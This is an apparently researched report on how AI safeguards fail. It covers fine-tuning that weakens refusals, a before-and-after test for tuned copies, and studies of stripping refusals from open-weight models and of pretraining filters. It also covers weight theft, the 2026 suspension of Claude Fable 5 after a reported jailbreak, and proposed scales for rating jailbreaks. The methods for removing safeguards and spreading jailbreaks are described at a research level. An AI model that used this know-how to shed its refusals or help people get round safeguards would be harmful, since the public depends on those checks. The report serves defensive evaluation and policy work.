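Customers can also train an already tuned copy further. The provider should compare every new copy with the original model, because otherwise small drops in refusal could add up without any single copy failing the test. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations, but it planned to shut down its built-in evaluation tools on 30 November 2026, so customers now need their own tools.

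### Keeping classifiers on the copy's answers

A separate classifier is probably the strongest defence against a malicious customer, because fine-tuning the model doesn't change it. A customer who has removed every refusal still has to get each request and answer past the classifier. This only helps if the provider runs the classifier on tuned copies as well as the standard product, so the provider should state that it does in any safety claim.

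Anthropic's January 2026 system relies partly on a probe of the model's internal activations. Fine-tuning changes those activations, so the probe could be less accurate on a fine-tuned copy than on the original, and the provider would need to check it again. Classifiers that use only the text don't have this problem.

Classifiers also cover few subjects. A provider might use them to block detailed answers about biological weapons but rely on the model's own refusals, which fine-tuning weakens, for stalking, fraud and suicide methods. The insurance engineer's public chatbot could therefore remain well protected on biological weapons while giving worse answers to someone in distress.

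### Limiting who may train

The simplest restriction is to sell fine-tuning to fewer people. After 7 May 2026, customers who had never fine-tuned a model with OpenAI could not start. OpenAI presents this as winding down a product, but it has the effect of a strict access rule. Microsoft lets ordinary users in a customer's organisation train a copy of a model, but only someone with an owner's role may deploy it. That gives a second person a chance to ask for test results.

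Neither restriction stops a bad customer who already has an account, or someone who steals one. They also don't prevent accidents, since the insurance engineer is the kind of customer every provider wants. Closing a service may make some accidents more likely, because customers who still need a tuned model can train an open one, as Tessl points out. Those customers would then have to build any checks themselves.

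Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that separate defences rarely add up to a secure system, but here they do cover different failures. Screening deals with openly harmful files, testing deals with the combined effect of the examples, and classifiers deal with dangerous answers in the subjects they cover. The remaining risk is a copy that behaves well in tests, answers badly in a subject the classifiers don't cover, and belongs to a customer who never checked it.

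### A before-and-after test

A customer or an auditor can look for this weakening without access to the weights. They send the same requests to the original model and the tuned copy, under the same settings, and count how many get different responses. Half the requests should be harmful, written in plain language and spread over the subjects that matter. The other half should be harmless requests that resemble them, to measure over-refusal.

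Let $n$ be the number of harmful requests, $a$ the number that only the copy answered, and $b$ the number that only the original answered. The rise in harmful answers is

$$d = \frac{a-b}{n}$$

and the approximate upper limit with 95% confidence is

$$d + \frac{1.645}{n}\sqrt{(a+b) - \frac{(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

A reasonable pass mark is an upper limit below two percentage points. The same formula works for the harmless requests, counting refusals instead of answers. The table gives invented results for 1,000 requests of each kind.

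| Requests | Original | Copy | Only the copy failed | Only the original failed | Rise | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (failure = answering) | 10 | 18 | 12 | 4 | 0.8 points | 1.5 points | Pass |
| Harmless (failure = refusing) | 20 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 points | 1.1 points | Pass |

The result depends on the sample size. With 250 harmful requests and the same rates, the copy would answer three that the original refuses, and the original would answer one that the copy refuses. The rise would still be 0.8 points, but the upper limit would be 2.1, so the copy would fail for lack of evidence. The formula is rough when the counts are this small, and an exact test is better for a close result.

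A copy can also pass overall while doing badly in one subject. Suppose the 1,000 harmful requests cover ten subjects equally, and the copy newly answers ten of the 100 about self-harm but is otherwise unchanged. The rise is one percentage point, with an upper limit of 1.5, so the copy passes. The tester should therefore check each subject separately and send 300 new requests in any subject where the copy newly answered more than three. If the subject is weapons or suicide, a person should read every new harmful answer before the copy goes into use.

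Several details can spoil the comparison:

- Models don't always give the same reply twice. The tester should send the harmful set to the original model a second time. If the original disagrees with itself on about as many requests as it disagrees with the copy, most of the difference is noise.
- The test requests must not resemble the training file. If the engineer adds refusals to the file to repair a weak copy, the next test needs different requests.
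- Microsoft warns that a tuned model may behave unexpectedly if its system prompt differs from the one in training. The tester should use the prompt that the finished product will have, and a few others if users can change it.
- A thousand harmful requests in an afternoon can look like misuse to the provider's monitoring, so the customer should ask permission first.

If the public can reach the copy, the tester should also try known public jailbreaks on both models. The customer should repeat the whole test after every training job, and again when the provider retires the base model. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna to customers whose GPT-4.1 copies stop working in January, and their old test results won't apply to the new model.

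This test is for customers who want to know whether their fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests. It won't find a hidden trigger, and a customer who removed the refusals on purpose has no reason to run it.

### What anyone can claim about a tuned copy

The original model's refusal results do not carry over to a tuned copy, even if the training data were harmless. A company that puts a tuned model on its website therefore can't cite the provider's published refusal rate for it. It can test both models and report the result, for example: "On 10 December we sent 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests to our copy and to the original. The rate of harmful answers was 0.8 percentage points higher for our copy, and we are 95% confident that the increase is less than two points."

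The provider's claim is harder to support because it must cover copies that customers haven't trained yet. The provider could hire outside testers, give them ordinary customer accounts and \$5,000 each, and ask them to get a copy with weakened refusals through all its checks. It could then report how many succeeded, how long they took and how many lost their accounts before succeeding. To measure how often customers weaken refusals by accident, the provider could run the before-and-after test on a random sample of its customers' copies. If none of 300 copies failed, it could claim that fewer than about 1% of the copies on its service would fail the test.

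## Holders of model weights

A company that hosts a model can screen requests, keep logs and close accounts. It can do none of this when someone else runs the weights on their own computer, because that person decides which programs run. Anyone can run a local copy once a developer publishes the weights, and Zingg and colleagues point out that nobody can enforce output filtering on local copies.

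Refusals trained into the weights come with the file, but the holder can remove most of them with a small amount of further training or a direct edit to the weights. Many holders don't need to do either. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) notes that other people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

The developer can't repair copies of a model after releasing its weights. If a tester reports a serious jailbreak in a hosted model, the company can fix it for everyone that evening, but with open weights the old file stays on people's disks. Zingg and colleagues add that light repairs aren't robust, so a lasting fix would probably require retraining.

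### How reliably people can remove refusals

For *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) altered 21 open models in nine ways, including harmless training that an ordinary business might do. They tried up to 40 settings for each combination of model and method. An automated grader scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully, specifically and convincingly they complied.

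The researchers counted only altered versions that lost no more than 10% of their score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the results would overstate the danger of alteration, because a badly damaged model might agree to everything and still be of little use. When they maximised harmful answers alone, one small model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59% to 18% on the test.

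Even with the limit, every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one method. Ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93 in a smaller trial, so greater size doesn't seem to protect a model's refusals.

The grader measured whether answers were specific and convincing, but such answers can still be wrong. To judge the danger, a developer also has to assess the model's knowledge.

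### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine the two measurements. Their toolkit, from FAR.AI, removes a model's refusals and compares its dangerous capability before and after. They estimate that capability as

$$E = c \cdot a$$

where $c$ is the share of dangerous requests the model complies with and $a$ is its accuracy on a test of related knowledge. The safety gap is $E$ without safeguards minus $E$ with them.

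The toolkit measures $c$ with 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, written with the help of another model. It measures $a$ with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects close to the dangerous ones. The WMDP questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The toolkit also reads the probability the model gives to each answer letter, which shows which answer it would choose even when it would have refused in words.

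The tests covered five Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The intact models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, and the models with their refusals removed complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest, and removing the refusals hardly changed it. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in each case, the safety gap (accuracy multiplied by the rise in compliance) would be about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest.

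The gap grows because the larger models contain more knowledge. With refusals intact, $E$ stayed roughly constant and below 0.05 for most sizes. A developer that tested only the released versions would therefore see almost no difference between a model with a little knowledge of dangerous biology and one with a lot.

Some of the gap comes from guessing. Each question has four choices, so a model that knew nothing would be right 25% of the time and still have a gap above 0.2 under this formula. After a correction for guessing, the smallest model's accuracy is 40% and the largest's is 80%, so the gap in real knowledge grows faster than the uncorrected gap.

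The formula also assumes a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, which could make $E$ too high. Dombrowski and colleagues tested only Llama and Qwen, and neither family had safeguards designed to resist tampering. Removing the refusals sometimes reduced the quality of ordinary answers by 10 to 30 percentage points, but one of the two methods they tried caused no noticeable drop, so a developer can't rely on this loss of quality to deter anyone.

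### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI ran a more demanding test before it released its open model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether someone could train the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. For biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

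Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI took the role of an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They removed gpt-oss's refusals, then trained it further on biology and cybersecurity with OpenAI's best methods. They kept the altered versions private.

The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, with little loss of general ability. On one test of long answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the altered model beat an expert baseline of about 20%. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one biology test and lower on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High".

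The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The released gpt-oss hadn't refused any of the cyber tests, so refusals weren't hiding any ability that the training could unlock. Without hints, neither the released model nor the altered version solved any of the simulated networks.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either area. Wallace and colleagues found that on most biology tests an existing open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. They had not given the other open models the same training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated what gpt-oss added.

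This is the right kind of evidence for assessing the risk from a weight holder, because it measures what the altered model can do. But OpenAI was testing its own product while deciding whether to release it, and Wallace and colleagues list reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training data were small and incomplete, their supporting software was simple, and they didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had removed before pretraining.

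They also warn against relying only on comparisons with other open models. Suppose each new release scores three points higher than the last, and each developer calls the increase small. After ten releases, open models would score 30 points higher. A developer therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that the technical reports for most frontier open models don't include tests of altered versions. Someone who wants to rely on the safety of a model whose report omits these tests has to run them or assume that the model will help with anything it learned about in training.

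### Training that resists alteration

Some researchers have tried to make refusals survive later training. A typical method simulates an attack during safety training and rewards the model for continuing to refuse. Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models and then attacked the defended models. On two of the models, four of the defences left the average harmfulness score after the attacks within 0.04 of the score for the undefended model.

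A published version of Llama-3-8B with a defence called TAR did somewhat better, with a worst score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But even before anyone attacked it, it scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model, so the defence had made the model safer partly by making it less capable in general.

A review cited by Hossain and colleagues explains why the original papers looked more promising. Developers often reported that these defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outsiders broke the best ones in only several hundred.

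Defences can work against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, a defence called Booster, with carefully chosen settings, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a hosted fine-tuning service, which can limit its customers' training, but it won't stop weight holders, who set their own limits. Under the full attack, harmfulness scores were at least 0.82 for every version of the defences in that comparison.

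### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

A developer can also try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about dangerous biology.

The filter began with a list of technical terms. It either removed any document containing at least two of them or passed the document to a classifier that judged whether it was really about the dangerous subject. The strictest version removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

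O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text restored none of that material in the filtered models, but it quickly undid the safeguards added later.

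The attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost only about \$136 at an assumed \$4 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing. The WMDP benchmark and its accompanying text cost more than \$200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material could be even harder to assemble. Nobody knows how much text an attacker would need.

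A user can get round the missing knowledge more directly by supplying it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. Adding a safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented the models from doing well. But every tested combination of defences failed when the attackers used both further training and supplied passages.

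O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can search for the passage could read it without a model's help. This is reassuring when the model only answers simple factual questions, but less so when a capable model can compare twenty papers, find the step that went wrong and write a plan. Their models were too small to test the second case.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general behaviour such as producing abuse. A model doesn't need rare knowledge to write a threatening letter. It could also be hard to remove the skills used in cyberattacks without making the model worse at programming.

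Mild filtering of pretraining data may have no effect. OpenAI roughly halved several biology data sets before pretraining gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model still performed as well on biology as they would expect from its general ability.

More recent evidence comes from models that process proteins instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at tasks involving viruses without harming their performance on other proteins, and that the effect was stronger in larger models. The paper calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but says protecting open models is still an unsolved problem.

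### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

After a filter removes documents on a subject, a model can still learn some of that subject from the remaining text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) therefore used some of the removed documents to push the model away from the subject while it learned everything else. The experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

Ordinary pretraining changes the weights $\theta$ to reduce the model's prediction error $\ell$. After every 50 ordinary steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step that increased the error on medical text. In simplified form:

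$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \ell_{\text{kept text}}(\theta) \qquad \text{(ordinary step)}$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta \nabla \ell_{\text{medical text}}(\theta) \qquad \text{(suppression step)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. They then trained each finished model on medical papers and counted how many training tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

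| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning afterwards | Filtering with suppression | Suppression compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

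The advantage of suppression grew with model size, while undoing unlearning applied after pretraining never took more than about 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is only about fifteen long books, or 0.01% of the amount of text used in pretraining, and medical papers are free and plentiful. The result is better evidence that developers should act during pretraining than that this method would delay a real attacker.

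Suppression also somewhat weakened the model on related subjects. In the largest model, it barely changed predictions of general text but hurt performance on biology questions more than filtering alone did. A developer that suppressed dangerous virology might therefore make its model less useful to vaccine researchers.

These token counts can't be compared directly with O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million, because the subjects, models and definitions of recovery all differ.

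### What refusals still do in an open model

When an organisation hosts an open model unchanged, the model's refusals apply to its users by default. If a hospital runs a downloaded Llama model for its staff, the hospital holds the weights, but a nurse using the chat window can only send prompts. The refusals limit the nurse much as they would on a commercial service, and the hospital can add its own classifiers and monitoring.

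The intact Llama models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested would typically have answered fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests from the hospital's users, while a copy with its refusals removed could have answered up to 95%. Zingg and colleagues also describe attackers who redistribute altered versions of a model, so the hospital should make sure that it has the developer's original file. It can detect changes by comparing the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the developer published.

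Some open models refuse very little even when unaltered. In a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, the safeguards on Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3 didn't block requests to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 on Hossain and colleagues' harmfulness scale before they altered it. An organisation should measure a model's default refusals before relying on them, and again if it trains the model on its own data.

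### How long the hosted model's advantage lasts

Refusals on a hosted model protect the public most when no open model can do what the hosted model refuses to do, but this advantage is temporary. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

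Estimates of the gap in general ability are similar. AISI's earlier trends report put it at four to eight months, using outside data. Epoch AI put it at four months in May 2026, well below its older estimate of six months to a year.

A gap of a few months can still be a large difference in ability. On offensive cyber tasks, including a benchmark built from 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models, and it couldn't manage the hardest levels. AISI's finding means that open models are about as good as the best closed models were a few months ago, not that they are nearly as good as today's best.

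Suppose a new ability first appears in a hosted model in December 2026. If downloadable models continue to lag hosted ones by four to seven months, one with similar ability will appear between April and July 2027, and people will be able to remove its refusals. A hosted model that stays in service for a year would then be ahead of downloadable models for only about a third to just over half of that time. After that, its refusals would still stop people who won't switch to another model, but not those determined to get the ability.

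A patient attacker could therefore wait for a comparable open-weight model instead of paying for a jailbreak. Waiting also avoids risking an account ban, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the open models are much cheaper to run. This option is less useful to attackers who need the newest capability immediately or can't afford the hardware for a large model, although renting the hardware may solve the second problem.

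The delay is useful if defenders use it to prepare. A software company could use five months to find and fix the flaws that a new model can exploit. Five months is probably too short to develop and distribute a vaccine, so the same delay gives much less protection against biological misuse. AISI warns that a shrinking delay leaves cyber defenders less time to prepare.

In a claim about how long a hosted model takes to jailbreak, the date matters as much as the number of hours. A developer that reports "a skilled team needs 200 hours to jailbreak our model" should also name the best open model available, say how its unrestricted ability compares with the hosted model's, and update the comparison whenever a stronger open model appears. The developer shouldn't treat the four-month lag as constant, because it could grow again, for example if the developers of the best open models stopped publishing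 their weights.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights of a hosted model gets its capabilities without waiting for open models to catch up. The thief can remove the refusals as easily as any other weight holder can, and the developer's other safeguards do not apply to the copy.

Protection therefore depends on the developer's security. The developer can, for example, limit how much data leaves the machines that store the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying it would take 100 days, which gives security staff a reasonable chance to notice. Giving fewer people access and requiring a second person to approve every copy would help against a dishonest employee.

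A jailbreak test can't show that model weights are safe from theft, so a developer needs to argue that separately and specify which thieves it expects to stop. Defending against a lone criminal is much easier than defending against a government that can recruit employees or tamper with equipment.

The developer should also estimate what a thief would gain. Testing the model without refusals or classifiers, as Anthropic does in its helpful-only trials, gives only a partial estimate, because a thief with money could train the model further, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. The developer of a hosted model therefore has a reason to run the same worst-case test even if it never plans to publish the weights. Pretraining filters would limit the thief too, since the stolen model wouldn't have learned the filtered material.

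A stolen copy also becomes outdated because it doesn't get the developer's later improvements. If open models match it within seven months, the thief then has little that other people can't download. Security therefore matters most in the first months after training, including the period before release, when outsiders may not know what the model can do.

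## Judging a reported jailbreak and how far down the tiers it spreads

When a skilled jailbreaker publishes a working method, people who could never have developed it can copy it. A developer's claim about low-effort misusers can therefore become false within a day, even if the model hasn't changed.

### From one finder to many users

CNAS describes how far a jailbreak can spread. At first, a single sophisticated team may have it. Then groups with some skill share methods. Later, someone may publish the technique, which readers must still turn into a working prompt, or the prompt itself, which anyone can paste. Low-effort misusers and boundary-pushers benefit mostly from the published prompt.

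Skilled people probably create the most reusable jailbreaks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* reports that expert-built attacks were far more likely than random ones to work in three or more dangerous domains.

After publication, the speed of the repair matters most. Suppose 10,000 low-effort misusers want help from a model, and a new public jailbreak works for half of those who find it. If 2% of the people who haven't yet found it do so each day, the number who get help within $t$ days is about

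$$10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times (1-0.98^{t})$$

A developer that fixes the jailbreak in three days lets about 290 people through, and one that takes 30 days lets through about 2,270. If each person had a 0.1% chance of success without the jailbreak, only ten would have succeeded. The formula doesn't include the time spent finding the jailbreak, so even if skilled people need hundreds of hours to find one, that gives no protection against people who copy it.

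### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its Mythos model, on 9 June 2026. Within days, according to CNAS, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and take the model offline. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it, inside or outside the United States. CNAS says this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

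Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time, covered Mythos 5 as well, and gave no specific details of the security concern. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. But nationality is a poor predictor of who would misuse a jailbreak, since a jailbreak would help an American criminal as much as a foreign one. The order stopped both only because Anthropic shut off access for everyone, including people who had never asked Fable about security.

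The government lifted the controls on 30 June after weeks of negotiation, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that in over 99% of cases, a new classifier blocks the technique Amazon found. Fable 5 returned with a wider safety margin than Anthropic's earlier models.

### What the two sides still dispute

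Anthropic first described the problem as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only verbal evidence. It later said the technique gave access to one kind of behaviour and involved only routine defensive work. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that less capable models, including the open model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Techzine agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admits it knows very little about the specifics.

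The government said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* says officials saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem. It quotes David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, who hoped Anthropic would fix the model and it would return to general release. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said his department had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5. The approval came after the repair, so it doesn't show how dangerous the original jailbreak was.

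Both accounts could be partly right. Amazon's researchers may have found flaws that many models can find, using a technique that might also have worked on much harder ones. Showing that Kimi K2.7 finds the same flaws doesn't tell us whether the technique works on harder ones. To test that, someone would have to use the jailbreak to search for flaws that weaker models miss and publish how often it succeeded. Anthropic's assurance that the technique unlocked only one behaviour is relevant, but Anthropic also wanted its product back on sale.

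*Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that the order might rest on a misunderstanding, and that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. CNAS also wants a standing process. Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for comparing their judgements, and three have now been proposed.

### Anthropic's draft

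Anthropic published a draft rating for cyber jailbreaks when it brought Fable 5 back. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on it with Anthropic. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if many of the answers are wrong and the attacker has to be an expert to pick out the good ones.
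- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the jailbreak works on. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack, once they know the method.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get the method. A public method gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

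Raters add the scores and convert the total to a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). They may then raise the level, but can't lower it. They might raise it because one output is severe enough by itself, because nobody can fix the problem soon, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other unfixed jailbreaks. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

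Adding the scores makes sense if each one is roughly a logarithm. Suppose the expected harm is $H = g \cdot b \cdot w \cdot d$, where $g$ is the harm that a single use adds, $b$ is the number of tasks it works on, $d$ is the number of people who can get the method, and $w$ is the share of them who can use it. Then

$$\log H = \log g + \log b + \log w + \log d$$

Anthropic says only that its scale is logarithmic in spirit, with each level several times more serious than the last, so treating the score as a sum of logarithms is an interpretation. It explains why a zero can mean two different things. A jailbreak that works on one vulnerability has $b = 1$, and $\log 1 = 0$, so that term adds nothing to the total, but the jailbreak can still be dangerous. If $g = 0$, the harm is zero however many people have the jailbreak. Since $\log 0$ is not a finite number, the scale needs a separate rule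 for this case.

The rule against lowering a level prevents a developer from reducing an inconvenient final rating, but the developer can still choose low scores on the four axes beforehand.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version 1.0

The Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released its own framework in November 2026. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists its four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which are close to Anthropic's axes. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the framework to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to rate software flaws. The Forum splits its rating into severity and likelihood and uses scores from 0 to 3.

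The Forum warns against relying on version 1.0 yet. It plans to test the scale on different jailbreaks and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. Like Anthropic's draft, version 1.0 covers only cyber jailbreaks, so developers still have no shared scale for rating jailbreaks that involve biological weapons.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that because nobody will ever fully solve jailbreaks, companies need a common rating to decide which to fix first, as they have for software flaws. The comparison is reasonable, but a jailbreak rating becomes outdated much faster. A software flaw usually stays the same until someone installs a patch, while a developer can change a hosted model's safeguards overnight, and the best competing model may change the following week.

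Kumari reports that Microsoft takes a different approach to incidents, judging severity by consequences, such as unauthorised access to a system, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. A jailbreak that only makes a chatbot ruder could be serious in an agent that controls a company's payments. A model's developer can use a technique rating to decide how quickly to fix the weakness, while a company can use an incident rating to decide how to respond to something that has already happened.

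### CNAS's four axes

CNAS proposed its scheme on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It has no numerical scores, and the assessors would be government bodies, namely CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would judge a jailbreak on four axes:

- Universality: whether it works for one prompt, for many prompts in one domain, or across several domains.
- Depth: whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
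- Unlocks: how dangerous the information or behaviour is, from things people can already get to severe harm that would otherwise be out of reach.
- Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

Depth, meaning how long a jailbreak keeps working, is the most useful addition. AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 worked on single exchanges before it worked on agent tasks, and a prompt published at that earlier point would have been much less dangerous than one published later. Anthropic's draft could count some of this difference under breadth, but two equally broad jailbreaks can differ greatly in depth.

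CNAS also bases the response on the assessment. The mildest response is to patch the one jailbreak. A developer can go further by fixing its safeguards more generally, limiting access to people whose identity it has verified, or cutting off the public. The government can also protect likely targets, for example by helping operators of important systems strengthen their security.

Two assessors using a scale without numbers could agree on all four axes and still disagree about whether to shut a model down. This is a smaller disadvantage than it seems, because a numerical scale can hide the same disagreement in the choice of scores.

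### Which axes describe the attacker

Some axes measure how much harm a jailbreak does in someone's hands, and others measure whose hands it can reach.

| Question | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm: what does it add? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Harm: how many tasks does it cover? | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| Harm: how long a task does it survive? | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |
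| Tier: who can get it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Tier: who can use it? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Diffusion |

A jailbreak that is hard to find and hard to use stays with skilled jailbreakers. One that is hard to find but easy to use stays with them only until someone publishes it. If a jailbreak is easy to find and easy to use, low-effort misusers have it, and the developer's claims about that tier are probably false.

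The tier axes measure skill with language models, and knowledge of the harmful subject affects only capability gain. For example, a secret jailbreak that is very useful to experts would score high on gain and 0 on discoverability.

Anthropic gives the highest gain score to output that helps experts, which can understate the harm from the low-effort tier. A jailbreak that teaches thousands of novices what every professional already knows would score lower, even if the novices did more harm in total. The rating should therefore also reflect how many people would use a jailbreak, because discoverability measures only how easily they can get it.

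### Scoring Log4Shell

Anthropic illustrates its rating with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free program that many companies' software uses to log events. When the flaw became public in December 2021, attackers could use it to run their own code on a huge number of servers. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find this flaw, either then or today.

The 2021 scores below are invented, except for breadth, which must be 0 because the jailbreak finds only one vulnerability. The result for today is Anthropic's.

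| Axis | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | 0 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 1 | Not scored |
| Result | 8 points, before any increase | CJS-0 |

Anthropic assumes that in 2021 no other tool or model could find Log4Shell, so the jailbreak would have given an attacker something nobody else had. Raters could also have raised the level above what eight points would give, because a new critical flaw in widely used software is one of the reasons Anthropic lists for doing so. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so an attacker gains nothing from having a model find it. The score for gain is therefore 0 and the rating stops there, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

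The zero applies only to finding Log4Shell, not to the jailbreak as a whole. If the same prompt could also make the model find next year's equivalent, its gain would be far from zero. A tester who tries a jailbreak only on famous old flaws will therefore tend to rate it too low. The same distinction matters in the Fable 5 dispute. If the jailbreak only let the model find flaws that Kimi K2.7 also finds, Anthropic's draft would rate it CJS-0, even though Techzine describes a prompt so short that almost anyone could have used it. If it let the model find even a few harder flaws, the gain would be above zero, and the jailbreak's ease of use would count heavily towards a higher level.

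The result depends on what counts as an existing tool. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that companies might benefit from a common approach. The choice is harder when a jailbreak works on several companies' models at once, because each company could say that the others' models already provide the same help and rate its own problem at zero. The baseline should therefore exclude help that other models give only because the same jailbreak works on them.

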